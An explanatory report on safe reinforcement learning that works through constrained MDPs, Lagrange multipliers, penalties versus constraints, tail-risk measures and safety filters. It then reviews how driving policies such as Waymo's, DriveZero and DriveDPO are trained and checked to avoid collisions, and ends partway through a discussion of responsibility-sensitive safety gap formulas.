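# Applications of safe reinforcement learning in driving, robotics, finance and language models

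## What is safe reinforcement learning, and what can a constraint say?

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a system by trial and reward while holding it to limits on harm. Harm means mostly collisions for a self-driving car, damaged joints or an injured bystander for a robot, heavy losses for a trading program, and dangerous advice for a language model. Ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) optimises a single number, the reward, so designers must use it to represent both what they want and what they want to avoid. Safe RL measures harm with a separate number, the cost, and sets a limit on it. Much depends on what the limit covers and which part of the system enforces it.

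### Learning by trial and error

In RL, the state describes the situation at one moment, such as the positions and speeds of a car and the cars around it. An action is something the system can do next, such as braking. After each action, the system enters a new state and receives a reward, a number that rates the result. The policy is the learned rule that maps a state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an episode.

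*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, a training algorithm now common across the field. PPO changes the policy in small steps by removing any gain from making an action much more or much less likely than it was under the previous version.

A system that learns by trial and error will sometimes try things that do damage. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a post that introduced simulated test tasks, gives the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble widgets. At first the arm moves at random and could hit anyone standing nearby. A barrier, or a switch that stops the arm when a person comes close, prevents this. No such barrier exists for a car in traffic or for a program that answers questions about medical emergencies.

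Harm can also come after training ends, even if training worked perfectly. Suppose a self-driving car earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. OpenAI points out that if the pay is high enough, reckless driving can earn more than careful driving, and a good algorithm will learn to drive recklessly.

### Reward under a limit

The standard mathematical form for safe RL is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), whose theory the mathematician Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A CMDP adds one or more costs, each with its own limit. With one cost, the problem is:

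maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ] ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, d is the limit, and E is the expected value, the average over many episodes. Many versions also shrink later terms by a discount factor slightly below one. The cost is often 1 when something bad happens and 0 otherwise.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind Safety Gym, proposed that the field adopt this form. They argued partly that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost further doesn't make the system meaningfully safer. A limit on cost can mark that point, which a weighted sum of reward and cost can't represent.

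### Two routes and a price

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route or a slow one, and the cost is the number of times it scrapes a fence or parked car. The fast route has a reward of 10 and an expected cost of 0.30, while the slow route has a reward of 6 and an expected cost of 0.05. The operator sets the limit at 0.10 scrapes per trip.

Always taking the fast route breaks the limit. Always taking the slow route leaves 0.05 of the allowance unused, which the robot can trade for reward. If it takes the fast route on a share p of its trips, its expected cost is 0.30p + 0.05(1 − p), which reaches 0.10 when p = 0.2. So the best policy takes the fast route one time in five, at random, and earns 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8 per trip. Such random mixing is a general feature of CMDPs. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*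 that Altman showed an optimal policy exists for finite problems, but it may have to choose among actions at random to use up the limit exactly.

The Lagrange multiplier, λ, is the weight given to cost in training. Training maximises reward minus λ times cost, so the fast route scores 10 − 0.30λ and the slow one 6 − 0.05λ. The two scores are equal at λ = 16, which is also the rate at which reward rises as the cost limit is relaxed. If the operator raises the limit from 0.10 to 0.11, the robot can take the fast route on 24% of trips, and its average reward rises from 6.8 to 6.96, a gain of 16 units of reward per unit of cost.

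Nobody has to work out the 16 in advance. The usual method starts λ at zero and updates it after each round of training:

new λ = λ + η × (measured cost − d), but never below zero

where η is a step size. Say η = 10. At λ = 0 the fast route wins, its cost exceeds the limit by 0.20, and λ goes up by 2. After eight such rounds λ stands at 16. If the robot breaks the tie in favour of the fast route, λ goes to 18, and the slow route wins. Each slow round comes in 0.05 under the limit and lowers λ by 0.5, so four slow rounds bring it back to 16, and the cycle repeats. One round in five is fast. Averaged over the cycle, the robot follows the best policy.

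But it doesn't have that policy at any single moment. An engineer who stops training at some round and ships the result gets a robot that always goes fast or always goes slow. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) studied the general problem in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third. No fixed weighting of the rewards produces this behaviour. They proved that if the multiplier keeps updating while the agent acts, then under mild assumptions the limits hold in the long run and the reward comes close to the best possible. They also showed that this guarantee is lost if the multiplier is frozen. They therefore train a policy that takes the multiplier as an extra input, and keep adjusting the multiplier in operation.

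Most practical systems do not go that far, and the same cycling is a nuisance when engineers train them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to PPO, as a small change to the code with a serious drawback. If the multiplier reacts too slowly, the policy breaks the limit in the meantime. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the instability a broadly recognised problem. A common fix, borrowed from industrial control, damps the swings by making the multiplier respond to how fast the cost is changing as well as to its accumulated excess.

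### Why not simply fine the system?

The simpler alternative is a penalty, a fixed deduction from the reward for each bad outcome, with no stated limit on how often it occurs. In the route example, any penalty below 16 per unit of cost makes the robot always take the fast route, at three times the permitted cost. Any penalty above 16 makes it always take the slow route and give up reward it could have earned within the limit. At exactly 16, every mixture of the two routes scores the same, so no fixed penalty makes the policy the operator asked for, taking the fast route on one trip in five, the single best option.

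*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves a similar result for a simple non-convex problem, non-convexity being typical of deep learning. The problem is to minimise cos x while keeping sin x under a limit, with x between 0 and π/2. With a penalty coefficient below 1, the solution ignores the limit. Above 1, it drives sin x all the way to zero, so no coefficient gives the correct answer, which lies in between. The paper also compares the two methods on a classification task where the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 penalty coefficients, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit the target, while 15 of 20 step sizes on the same grid did with a Lagrange multiplier. *Position* acknowledges that a finer search might have found a working coefficient, but each try requires a full training run. In another of its examples, where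 a network had to lose half its parameters, a search by repeated halving took seven runs.

Penalty coefficients are also hard to choose outside safety work. Trust region policy optimisation, the algorithm that PPO was meant to simplify, limits the size of each policy change with a constraint, even though the theory behind it uses a penalty. Schulman and colleagues chose a constraint because it is hard to find one coefficient that works across different problems, or even throughout a single one.

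Constraints also improve accountability, which may matter more than the mathematical argument for them. An outsider can check whether a system stays within a limit of 0.10 scrapes per trip, but a penalty of 12 gives them nothing to check. Ramirez and colleagues observe that lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes the safety requirement but passes for routine tuning, while raising a limit visibly changes the specification.

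Penalties still suit soft preferences, such as a smooth ride, where nobody has a threshold in mind. Constraints also don't settle what counts as harm. The standing objection to constrained RL is that somebody still has to write the cost function, and if it omits a hazard, the system will be unsafe even when it records no violations. Ray and colleagues accept that this specification problem remains. They answer that people's judgements can train a cost function as well as a reward function, and that a rule such as "do not strike a human" should carry over between tasks, while a reward for assembling widgets will not.

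Constraints also reduce performance, sometimes a great deal. Across the 18 constrained Safety Gym tasks, PPO-Lagrangian cut the excess over the cost limit to 2.6% of what plain PPO incurred, but its return fell to 24% of plain PPO's. Constrained policy optimisation, a rival method, kept 78% of the return but left 59% of the excess. These figures are from 2019, but the newest tests show the same trade-off.

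### Four kinds of constraint

The robot's limit of 0.10 applies to the average over all trips, so the robot can meet it overall while exceeding it on one route. On one trip in five, it takes a fast route where the average is three times the limit, and those trips produce 60% of all scrapes. The slow route's lower average does not protect residents on the fast route. Whether this is acceptable depends on the harm, and researchers have developed other kinds of limit for cases where it is not.

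| Constraint | Formula | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | E[c₁ + … + cₙ] ≤ d | Average scrapes per trip |
| Limit at every step | cₜ ≤ d for every step t | Torque on a robot's joint |
| Probability of violation | P(an unsafe state at any step) ≤ δ | A walking robot's chance of falling |
| Conditional value at risk | CVaR_α(C) ≤ d | Portfolio losses |

**Expected cumulative cost** is the CMDP's own constraint and by far the most popular. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) attributes this to convenience, since cost adds up over an episode just as reward does. Reward minus λ times cost is therefore an ordinary reward, and any RL algorithm can work on it. The weakness, which the resident noticed, is that a policy can meet the limit by "balancing rare, catastrophic failures against a large number of safe runs",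 as *SteinGate* (2026), a paper on tail-sensitive training, puts it.

**A limit at every step**, or hard constraint, permits no such balancing. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot's motors, where exceeding the torque limit once can ruin the hardware, so keeping the average below the limit is not enough. Some papers use the same phrase for a weaker limit. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026), for example, limits the mean cost at each step and tolerates violations while the system explores, provided that their total grows slowly. A true hard constraint limits the cost that actually occurs. It can easily be impossible to satisfy. Neither of the robot's routes rules out a scrape, so if scrapes were forbidden entirely, the robot could not leave the depot.

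A hard constraint at each step can also enforce a strict budget for a whole episode. Suppose the total cost of an episode must never exceed 25, and the system has already used 22. The next step may then cost at most 3. Wachi and colleagues show that, in general, a limit on the total that must hold in every episode is equivalent to limiting the cost of each step to the remaining budget.

**A limit on the probability of violation** counts unsafe episodes instead of unsafe steps. If a robot grinds along a wall for ten steps, that adds ten units of cost under an expected-cost constraint but counts as only one violation here. This probability is hard to optimise directly, so the usual approach is to limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than that expected number, so keeping the number under δ also keeps the probability under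 δ, though this can be stricter than necessary. The two are equal if the first failure ends the episode, as when a spacecraft crashes on landing, and there is no discounting. The constraint ignores severity, so a light touch counts the same as a wreck.

**Conditional value at risk** (CVaR) does register severity. It is the average over the worst given share of outcomes. Take 100 equally likely losses, of which the five largest are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 110. Their mean is 50, and that is the CVaR at the worst 5%. The general formula, for a share α of episodes and a total episode cost C, is

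CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) × ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

where F⁻¹(u) is the cost level that a share u of episodes stays at or below. The measure came into wide use in portfolio management, where the size of a loss matters as much as its frequency. For all-or-nothing harms it is less helpful. If a trip brings either one scrape or none, then the worst 5% of trips all contain a scrape on the slow route and on the fast route alike, so CVaR at that level is 1 for both and cannot tell them apart.

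A policy's average cost can be within budget while its worst episodes far exceed it. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example where 90 out of 100 episodes have zero cost and ten have a cost of 100. The mean is 10, within a budget of 25, but the CVaR at the worst 10% is 100. Tetteh and Fleming then measured five standard safe RL algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with the same budget. The worst tenth of episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget.

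The results differ a little from the paper's title, however, because eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task also broke the limit on the mean. Only constrained policy optimisation, on the easiest task, was safe on average and unsafe in the tail, with a mean cost of 19 and a tail cost of 139, and it earned roughly a ninth of the reward that the best algorithms did. Each combination had only one to four training runs. The immediate finding is that these algorithms often fail to meet the limit they train on, and do even worse in the tail.

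Specifying a constraint does not guarantee a policy that meets it. In their follow-up, Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stronger or tail-aware constraint on the navigation tasks, in 38 training runs. Each time they tightened the constraint, the reward collapsed before the tail came within budget. On two simulated running tasks, where the cost comes from exceeding a speed limit, several quite different methods brought the tail within budget and kept the reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference lies in the task, because tail control works where episodes that are both safe and productive are common, and such episodes are rare in a field crowded with hazards.

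### Three places to enforce a limit

A limit can be built into the **training objective**, for example with a Lagrange multiplier. This is the most flexible approach because it needs only a measurable quantity to limit. Safe RLHF, a method for training language models, uses it to limit harmful answers. The drawback is that the limit applies only during training, and nothing checks the finished policy's actions in operation.

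The limit also may not hold while the system is still learning. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that many CMDP algorithms are safe only once training has converged. Their own method aims for safety in every training episode. It keeps a collection of plausible models of how the world responds to actions, and accepts a policy only if it meets the cost limit in all of them. As data come in, the models agree more closely and the method can accept less cautious policies. The designers must start with a rough model whose error they can bound and at least one policy that is safe under every model within that bound. Without some such knowledge, they point out, nobody can certify any policy as safe. Even with it, the limit applies to expected cost, so a single run can still exceed it.

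**Restricting the available actions** is cruder and often better. A final layer can keep every torque command within the permitted range, or the software can remove forbidden actions from the list before the policy chooses. The policy then cannot break the rule during or after training. Ramirez and colleagues advocate multipliers, but they recommend direct enforcement wherever the problem's structure permits it. This method works for limits on the action itself, such as "never apply more than 40 newton-metres", but not for "never fall over", because whether the robot falls depends on what happens after the action.

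Engineers enforce such limits with a **safety filter**, also known as a shield, which blocks or changes a policy's unsafe actions at run time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, divides a filter into a monitor, which evaluates each proposed command, and an intervention, which replaces the unsafe ones. The filter leaves the policy itself unchanged. It can also check commands that don't come from a policy. *Safety with Agency* (2025), for example, puts one between a human racing driver and the car.

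A good filter has to look ahead because, as *Human-AI Safety* (2024) explains, an action can break no limit now and still lead to a state from which disaster is unavoidable. A car doing 100 kilometres an hour, 30 metres from a stationary lorry, can no longer brake in time to avoid a collision. The filter must therefore step in at the last moment when a safe way out exists. Techniques for finding that moment include control barrier functions, which restrict how fast a system may approach an unsafe state, and, for cars, responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of formal rules on distance and right of way.

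The filter protects the system only if it has up-to-date estimates of the state, a safe alternative to switch to, and a fallback for when its own calculation doesn't finish in time. If that calculation is based on dry asphalt, the filter will intervene too late on an icy road, but basing it on ice everywhere would make the filter interfere constantly.

These three approaches combine well. For example, a policy that meets its budget in expectation can still take isolated unsafe actions, so *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a filter whose threshold for each action depends on the remaining budget and the number of steps left.

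### From the simulator to the street

Most RL systems learn in simulators, where crashes do no real harm. But training this way creates the simulation gap, the difference between the simulator a policy was trained in and the world it acts in. Real floors have different friction from simulated ones, sensors lag, and people do things that no programmer anticipated. A policy with a cost of 0.08 in simulation may therefore have a different cost in the real world. Ramirez and colleagues list this among the objections to their own position, noting that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data. They add, fairly, that penalties do no better. Vignola and colleagues treat the gap as a quantity and build a bound on it into their guarantee, which holds only as long as the bound is right.

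For that reason it matters a good deal where somebody obtained a result, and three labels mark the difference:

- **Deployed** systems are in real service, with customers, the public or real money.
- **Field-tested** systems have run on real vehicles, robots or markets in a trial.
- **Proposed** systems have results only from simulation or a benchmark.

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) judged in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that most applications of RL were only simulations and did not take safety into account. The Safety Gym scores and the tail measurements above fall under "proposed". Vignola and colleagues also ran their method on robot hardware, so it counts as field-tested.

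The labels describe how far a system has progressed from simulation to deployment, which is independent of how strong its constraint is. A deployed system may have only a penalty in its reward, and a method backed by a proof may have been tested only in simulation.

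## How are driving policies trained to avoid collisions?

Most end-to-end driving policies, which turn camera images and other inputs directly into a planned path, first learn by imitation. Engineers record human drivers and train the policy to predict what the driver did next. RL tends to come later, in post-training, when the policy can already drive fairly well.

### Why copying good drivers is not enough

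Good drivers seldom come close to crashing, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to recover from dangerous situations. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), which describes a model that generates driving video for training and testing, found too few collisions and other emergencies in ordinary data, so it created more. One set of simulated drives disturbed the behaviour of the car itself, and another disturbed the behaviour of a nearby vehicle. Starting from 10,000 real clips, it also used a video generator to add hazards, after checking each written scenario for plausible reaction times and braking distances.

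Another weakness of policies that copy recorded drivers is that small errors compound, and more crash footage does not fix this. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a car that drifts slightly from the centre of its lane. The recorded drivers were rarely in that position, so the policy has little to copy, drifts further and may leave the road. Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second, and one in 10,000 is a mistake it cannot recover from. A 20-minute trip takes 12,000 decisions, so the policy would finish about 30% of such trips.

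Imitation also treats dangerous and harmless errors alike, because the usual training loss is the distance between the planned path and the human's. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of emergency braking. A plan that stops two metres short of where the human stopped has the same error as one that stops two metres past that point, but only the second may hit the car in front.

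### Practice in a simulator

In RL, the policy drives during training, so its training covers the situations that its own errors lead to. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a December 2025 post by Waymo, describes the largest published example. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, builds three systems on one shared model. The Driver plans the car's path, the Simulator generates traffic, weather and sensor readings, and the Critic evaluates the driving. In the inner training loop, the Driver practises in the Simulator and receives "rewards or penalties based on its actions".

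An outer loop uses records of real driverless trips. The Critic flags poor driving in these records, and Waymo generates better alternatives to train the Driver on. The revised Driver must pass tests in the Simulator and Waymo's safety review before release. This loop addresses compounding errors directly because the training examples come from situations that the Driver itself got into. By the time of the post, Waymo had driven well over 100 million miles without a human driver, far more than it ever recorded with one.

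Waymo's deployed Driver is trained with penalties, but the company does not disclose what earns a penalty, how large the penalties are compared with the rewards for progress, or whether training includes a constraint on collision frequency. A separate onboard layer also checks the Driver's plans, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its safety comes from RL.

*DriveZero* (2026), by Hao He, Chengcheng Hu and colleagues at Xiaomi's car division, trains a teacher policy and a student policy. The teacher receives the exact positions of other road users, a map and the state of the traffic lights. It trains with PPO from a random start, without copying human driving. The student receives only camera images and learns to reproduce the teacher's paths. This makes RL more practical, since simulating positions takes much less computation than rendering images. The simulator ran up to 196,608 scenes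 at once on 96 graphics processors for 21 hours, which comes to roughly 330 years of driving. Each scene began from a real recording, but a random 3% of the vehicles ahead could brake hard without warning.

The teacher's reward contains no cost limit. A collision deducts 1.0, leaving the road deducts a base of 2.0, adjusted for speed, and reaching a goal point adds 0.5. At every step the simulator also multiplies six scores between 0 and 1, for factors such as speeding, comfort and time to collision (the seconds until impact if nobody changes speed or course). Because the scores are multiplied, high scores on five of them cannot make up for a low score on the sixth. Flawless driving for a 22-second episode earns 1.0 from this part of the reward. A collision therefore cancels the reward for an episode of perfect driving, or for reaching two goal points. It also ends the episode, so the car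 loses any reward it would have earned afterward.

The Xiaomi team tested the camera-only student on NAVSIM, a benchmark with about 12,000 test moments from real recordings. For each one the policy plans the next four seconds, and the score is

N × D × (5P + 5T + 2C) / 12

where N stands for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, D for staying on the drivable area, P for progress, T for time to collision and C for comfort. The best version of the student scored 95.3 out of 100, and the recorded human drivers scored 94.8. But the humans had a perfect 100 for avoiding collisions, and the student had 99.2. The student was also slightly worse at staying on the road and keeping its time to collision up. Its whole lead came from progress, at 92.5 against 87.5. On this benchmark, a policy can beat the human driver by getting further in four seconds while crashing slightly more often.

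The teacher was also tested on nuPlan, a harder test in which it drove through 15-second simulated scenes and its actions affected what happened next. Its collision score ranged from 97.4 to 98.9 out of 100, so it was at fault for collisions in at least 1% of scenes in every setting. That rate is far too high for a public road, though some of the scenes are deliberately hard, and in half of the settings the other traffic replays recorded movements without reacting to the teacher.

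*DriveZero* also suggests that RL helped because the teacher can drive the same scene towards many destinations, whereas a recording of a human shows one path to one destination. In a comparison with a smaller vision model, students that copied the teacher's paths scored 93.6, slightly below the 93.9 of students that copied humans. They scored higher, at 94.4, only when they also copied the teacher's paths to other destinations in the same scenes.

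Xiaomi has run a version of the teacher on a small fleet of cars, including on a crowded city road. The company calls this deployment but gives no figures for mileage, takeovers or crashes. Under this report's labels, the teacher is field-tested and the camera-only student is still at the proposed stage.

### Ranking safe plans above unsafe ones

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a post-training method borrowed from language models. It uses pairs of outputs, one better than the other, to shift the policy towards the better one. Shang and colleagues applied it to a policy that chooses among 8,192 fixed candidate paths by giving each a probability.

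The policy is first trained to match a target that combines how close each path is to the human driver's with the path's NAVSIM score, which gets ten times the weight. Two terms, one for avoiding at-fault collisions and one for staying within the drivable area, multiply the rest of the NAVSIM score, so a path that gets zero on either has almost no probability in the target. However, the policy only approximates the target, and it still has a fair chance of choosing some dangerous paths.

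The DPO stage goes after those. For each scene, it draws 1,024 paths from the policy and takes the one with the best target score as the preferred path, a₊. The obvious rejected path would be the worst of the 1,024, but such a pair is too easy to teach the policy much. Shang and colleagues instead discard all paths with a NAVSIM score of 0.3 or more, and from the remainder reject the path closest to the human's, a₋. It looks like ordinary driving and is unsafe. Training then minimises

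loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(a₊) / π₀(a₊)) − log(π(a₋) / π₀(a₋)) ] )

π is the probability under the current policy, π₀ is the probability under a fixed reference policy, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the policy responds. If the two policies start out identical, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.693. Doubling the probability of the safe path and halving that of the unsafe one lowers the loss to 0.626.

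The DPO stage raised the overall NAVSIM score from 88.8 to 90.0. The collision component rose from 97.9 to 98.5, closing more than a quarter of the gap to 100. Pairing the best path with the worst raised the overall score to only 89.3, so more than half of the gain came from the choice of rejected path.

These results should be discounted somewhat because the same formula was used to train and grade the policy. NAVSIM's traffic also doesn't respond to the car. On Bench2Drive, a simulator benchmark where other vehicles do respond, the policy completed only 30.6% of routes on time and without a violation. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed formula cannot capture every risk.

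DriveDPO trains on preferences, which restrict a policy less than constraints do. Its loss makes an unsafe path less likely relative to a safe one, but it sets no formal limit on how often the policy may choose an unsafe path. The method has only been proposed.

### A limit that looks ahead

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets a formal limit for a car on a slippery road with an obstacle ahead. The cost has to account for future danger, as a safety filter does, because a cost that only counts collisions would register the danger too late. Swerving too hard can also make the car skid.

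Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a mathematical method for finding the states from which a system can still stay safe. It starts from a function h(x) of the car's state x, which is positive if the car overlaps the obstacle or has become unstable, and negative otherwise. A second function, V(x), gives the worst value of h that lies ahead if the car responds as well as it can. Leaving out disturbances such as bumps, it satisfies

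V(x) = max( h(x), min V(x′) )

where x′ is the next state and the minimum runs over the available actions. A state is as bad as the present situation or the best available future, whichever is worse. If V is zero or below, the car still has a way out.

Calculating V exactly means covering every combination of the six state variables, and a grid with 100 values for each would have a trillion cells. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to estimate V. Five professional test drivers made more than 300 avoidance runs in a real car, and mirroring and shifting the recordings produced about 4.4 million samples. The theory assumes the worst possible disturbance at each step, but the training formula uses the next state that the car actually recorded. The estimate therefore covers only disturbances like those in the test runs, and the mathematical guarantee does not apply to it.

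The estimate then serves as the cost in a CMDP. The cost is zero while V is zero or below, and rises to 1 as the car goes further past the point of no return. The expected discounted total cost is limited to 1.0. A Lagrange multiplier enforces this limit, with the damping from industrial control described earlier. In addition to this constraint, the reward still includes fixed penalties for collisions, leaving the road and turning too far off course.

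In simulation, three versions of the method avoided the obstacle in all ten runs, but they differed in how often the car then got past it and reached the target point. The full method succeeded every time. The version with an ordinary multiplier instead of the damped one succeeded in 90% of runs, and the version that used h instead of V as the cost, so that the cost reflected only present danger, succeeded in 70%. Looking ahead prevented no additional collisions in this test, but it left the car better able to recover after the swerve.

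The team then tested the policy in a production saloon, a Changan Deepal SL03, driving it towards a stationary obstacle at about 15 metres per second (54 km/h). The surface had a friction coefficient of about 0.3, and the team had switched off the car's electronic stability control. At that speed and grip, a car needs about 38 metres to stop, so steering may be the only way to avoid the obstacle. The team compared the policy with a conventional controller that plans a collision-free path and follows it.

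Both cars avoided the obstacle, but the learned policy kept a larger margin and steered less sharply. Its peak steering angle was 5.0 degrees, compared with 11.3 for the other car, and its peak sideways speed was 0.67 metres per second, compared with 1.24. It also turned at half the rate. These results are promising, but Jiang and colleagues report only one such field comparison, and the obstacle did not move.

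### Learning from the driver who takes over

Training on real roads avoids the simulation gap, but a safety driver has to prevent crashes. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Alex Kendall and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a real car to teach it to follow a lane using one camera. The reward was the distance the car covered before the safety driver took control. Each intervention ended the run, and the policy did not learn from how the driver handled the situation.

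Newer methods learn from the moments when a human supervisor takes over. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and cars. Whenever the human took over, their algorithm gave the human's action a value of +1 and the action it replaced a value of −1. It then spread these values to moments when nobody intervened by making the value of each action depend on what came after it. The method uses no other reward, collision penalty or cost limit, so the vehicle learns what to avoid only from the supervisor's interventions.

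Training took 100,000 steps at ten per second, or just under three hours, though Li and colleagues report it as two. Takeovers fell at first, rose again at around 50,000 steps when the vehicle met busier traffic, and stopped on the training route by 80,000. The vehicle also handled a second route it had not trained on. The road results consist of takeover rates and example manoeuvres, with no crash count, so they show that the field test worked on two campus routes but provide little evidence about rare events.

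In simulation, a policy trained with a human supervisor had about 32 collisions in 50,000 training steps. The same kind of algorithm trained alone had about 7,440 in a million steps, more than ten times the rate. After training, the policy trained with a supervisor reached its destination in 83% of test episodes, compared with 77% for the one trained alone. The human acts as a safety filter only during training, and the method does not replace that protection afterwards.

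A takeover also comes only once the situation is already bad. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach the policy about the moments before a takeover. Their policy writes a short description of what it is about to do and then drives accordingly. In the Bench2Drive simulator, an expert took control if the policy went half a second without slowing when it should have, if a collision was less than a second away, or if the car was stuck. The expert was a rule-based program with full knowledge of the simulated world, so the policy was not learning from people.

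Gao and colleagues trained the policy to produce a warning, such as an instruction to stop now, one second before each takeover. They then trained it with RL in two-second reconstructions of the same scenes. The reward fell with distance from the expert's path and dropped by 30 for each step in which the car overlapped another road user. Three rounds of this training raised the share of routes completed on time and without a violation from 64.8% to 73.7%. The method penalizes collisions but sets no constraint on them, and it was tested only in simulation.

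### Do collision penalties teach timid driving?

One objection to collision penalties is that a large enough penalty will train a car to crawl and hesitate at every junction, because a car that never moves never incurs the penalty. The delivery robot behaved similarly when a high penalty kept it on the slow route.

A low crash count does not show that a policy drives well. In simulator tests by Li and colleagues, the policy with the fewest crashes per episode was a pure imitator, with 0.12 compared with 0.39 for the human demonstrator, but it never reached its destination. The imitator was trained without a collision penalty, so a penalty cannot have caused this result.

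A collision penalty can make a policy too timid, so training usually rewards progress as well, and the best direct test suggests that this works. When Gao and colleagues repeated one round of training without the collision penalty, the success rate stayed at 68.8%, but the average time to collision fell from 8.16 to 7.54 seconds. The penalty had therefore widened the safety margin without reducing the number of completed routes. When Shang and colleagues trained on the NAVSIM score alone, with no human paths, the policy became less timid. Its progress score rose from 84.0 to 85.9, while its collision-avoidance score fell from 97.9 to 95.3.

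Other changes aimed at safer driving have had mixed effects on progress:

| Change in training | Effect on safety | Effect on progress |
|---|---|---|
| Best-against-worst preference pairs (Shang and colleagues) | Collision score 97.9 → 98.4 | Progress score 84.0 → 83.5 |
| Pairs that reject human-like but unsafe paths (Shang and colleagues) | Collision score 97.9 → 98.5 | Progress score 84.0 → 84.3 |
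| Three rounds of takeover training (Gao and colleagues) | Time to collision 7.23 → 8.08 s | Speed relative to traffic unchanged |
| 237,000 extra simulated scenes, tested from disturbed positions (*DriveZero*) | Collision score 90.5 → 94.6 | Progress score 81.2 → 76.2 |
| Added reward term for obeying red lights (*DriveZero*) | Violations 3.88% → 2.03% | Overall score down 1.2 to 3.1 points |

The fourth row shows the clearest trade-off. On these difficult scenes, the student scored five points worse on progress and about four points better on collisions, which most passengers would accept. In the last row, part of the loss may come from the benchmark, whose score has no term for running red lights. A policy that stops for them loses points for progress without gaining any for stopping.

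Collision penalties therefore do not always make a policy too cautious, and the rest of the reward matters at least as much. However, the evidence is incomplete because NAVSIM counts only collisions that are the car's own fault, so a car that brakes for no reason and gets hit from behind may keep a perfect collision score. In principle, a constraint should help prevent excessive caution, because its multiplier stops increasing the penalty once the cost is under the limit. The slippery-road experiment could not test this because the policy controlled only the steering and could not slow the car, while a separate controller held the speed.

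## How does a separate check stop a learned driver's unsafe plan?

Even a well-trained driving policy will sometimes plan something dangerous, so engineers add a safety filter that checks each plan while the car is on the road. Krasowski (2024) explains in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* that to check the policy beforehand instead, they would have to work out every traffic situation the car could meet, test the policy in all of them, and start again after each update. The filter only has to check the plan for the situation the car is in.

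Suppose a car is following a van at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Its policy proposes a trajectory, a list of positions and speeds for the next few seconds, that moves the car closer to the van before a lane change. The filter uses this trajectory and the sensors' estimates of where other road users are to check whether the car could still avoid a crash if the van braked hard. If so, the trajectory goes to the controller, the software that turns it into steering, throttle and brake commands. If not, the controller receives a safer trajectory instead, often one that slows or stops the car. The policy proposes a new trajectory a fraction of a second later, and the filter checks that one too.

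The result depends heavily on how hard the filter assumes the van could brake.

### How large a gap is safe?

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) is a set of formal driving rules from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents the rules, which are meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash and can make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. They don't guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop the cars around it from hitting it, and the only way to avoid such positions is not to drive.

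For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind and w that of the one in front. The response time is ρ, and a is the most the car behind might accelerate during it. After that, the car behind brakes at b or harder, while the one in front brakes at B at most. The first three terms add up to the distance the car behind needs to stop, and the last is the distance the one in front covers before it stops.

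Take v = w = 20 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. Changing only the assumed braking gives very different answers:

| Braking the car can count on (m/s²) | Hardest braking assumed for the van (m/s²) | Minimum gap (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 32.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 40.4 |
| 4 | 10 | 45.4 |
| 4 | Stops instantly | 65.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 22.0 |
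| 3 | 8 | 58.8 |

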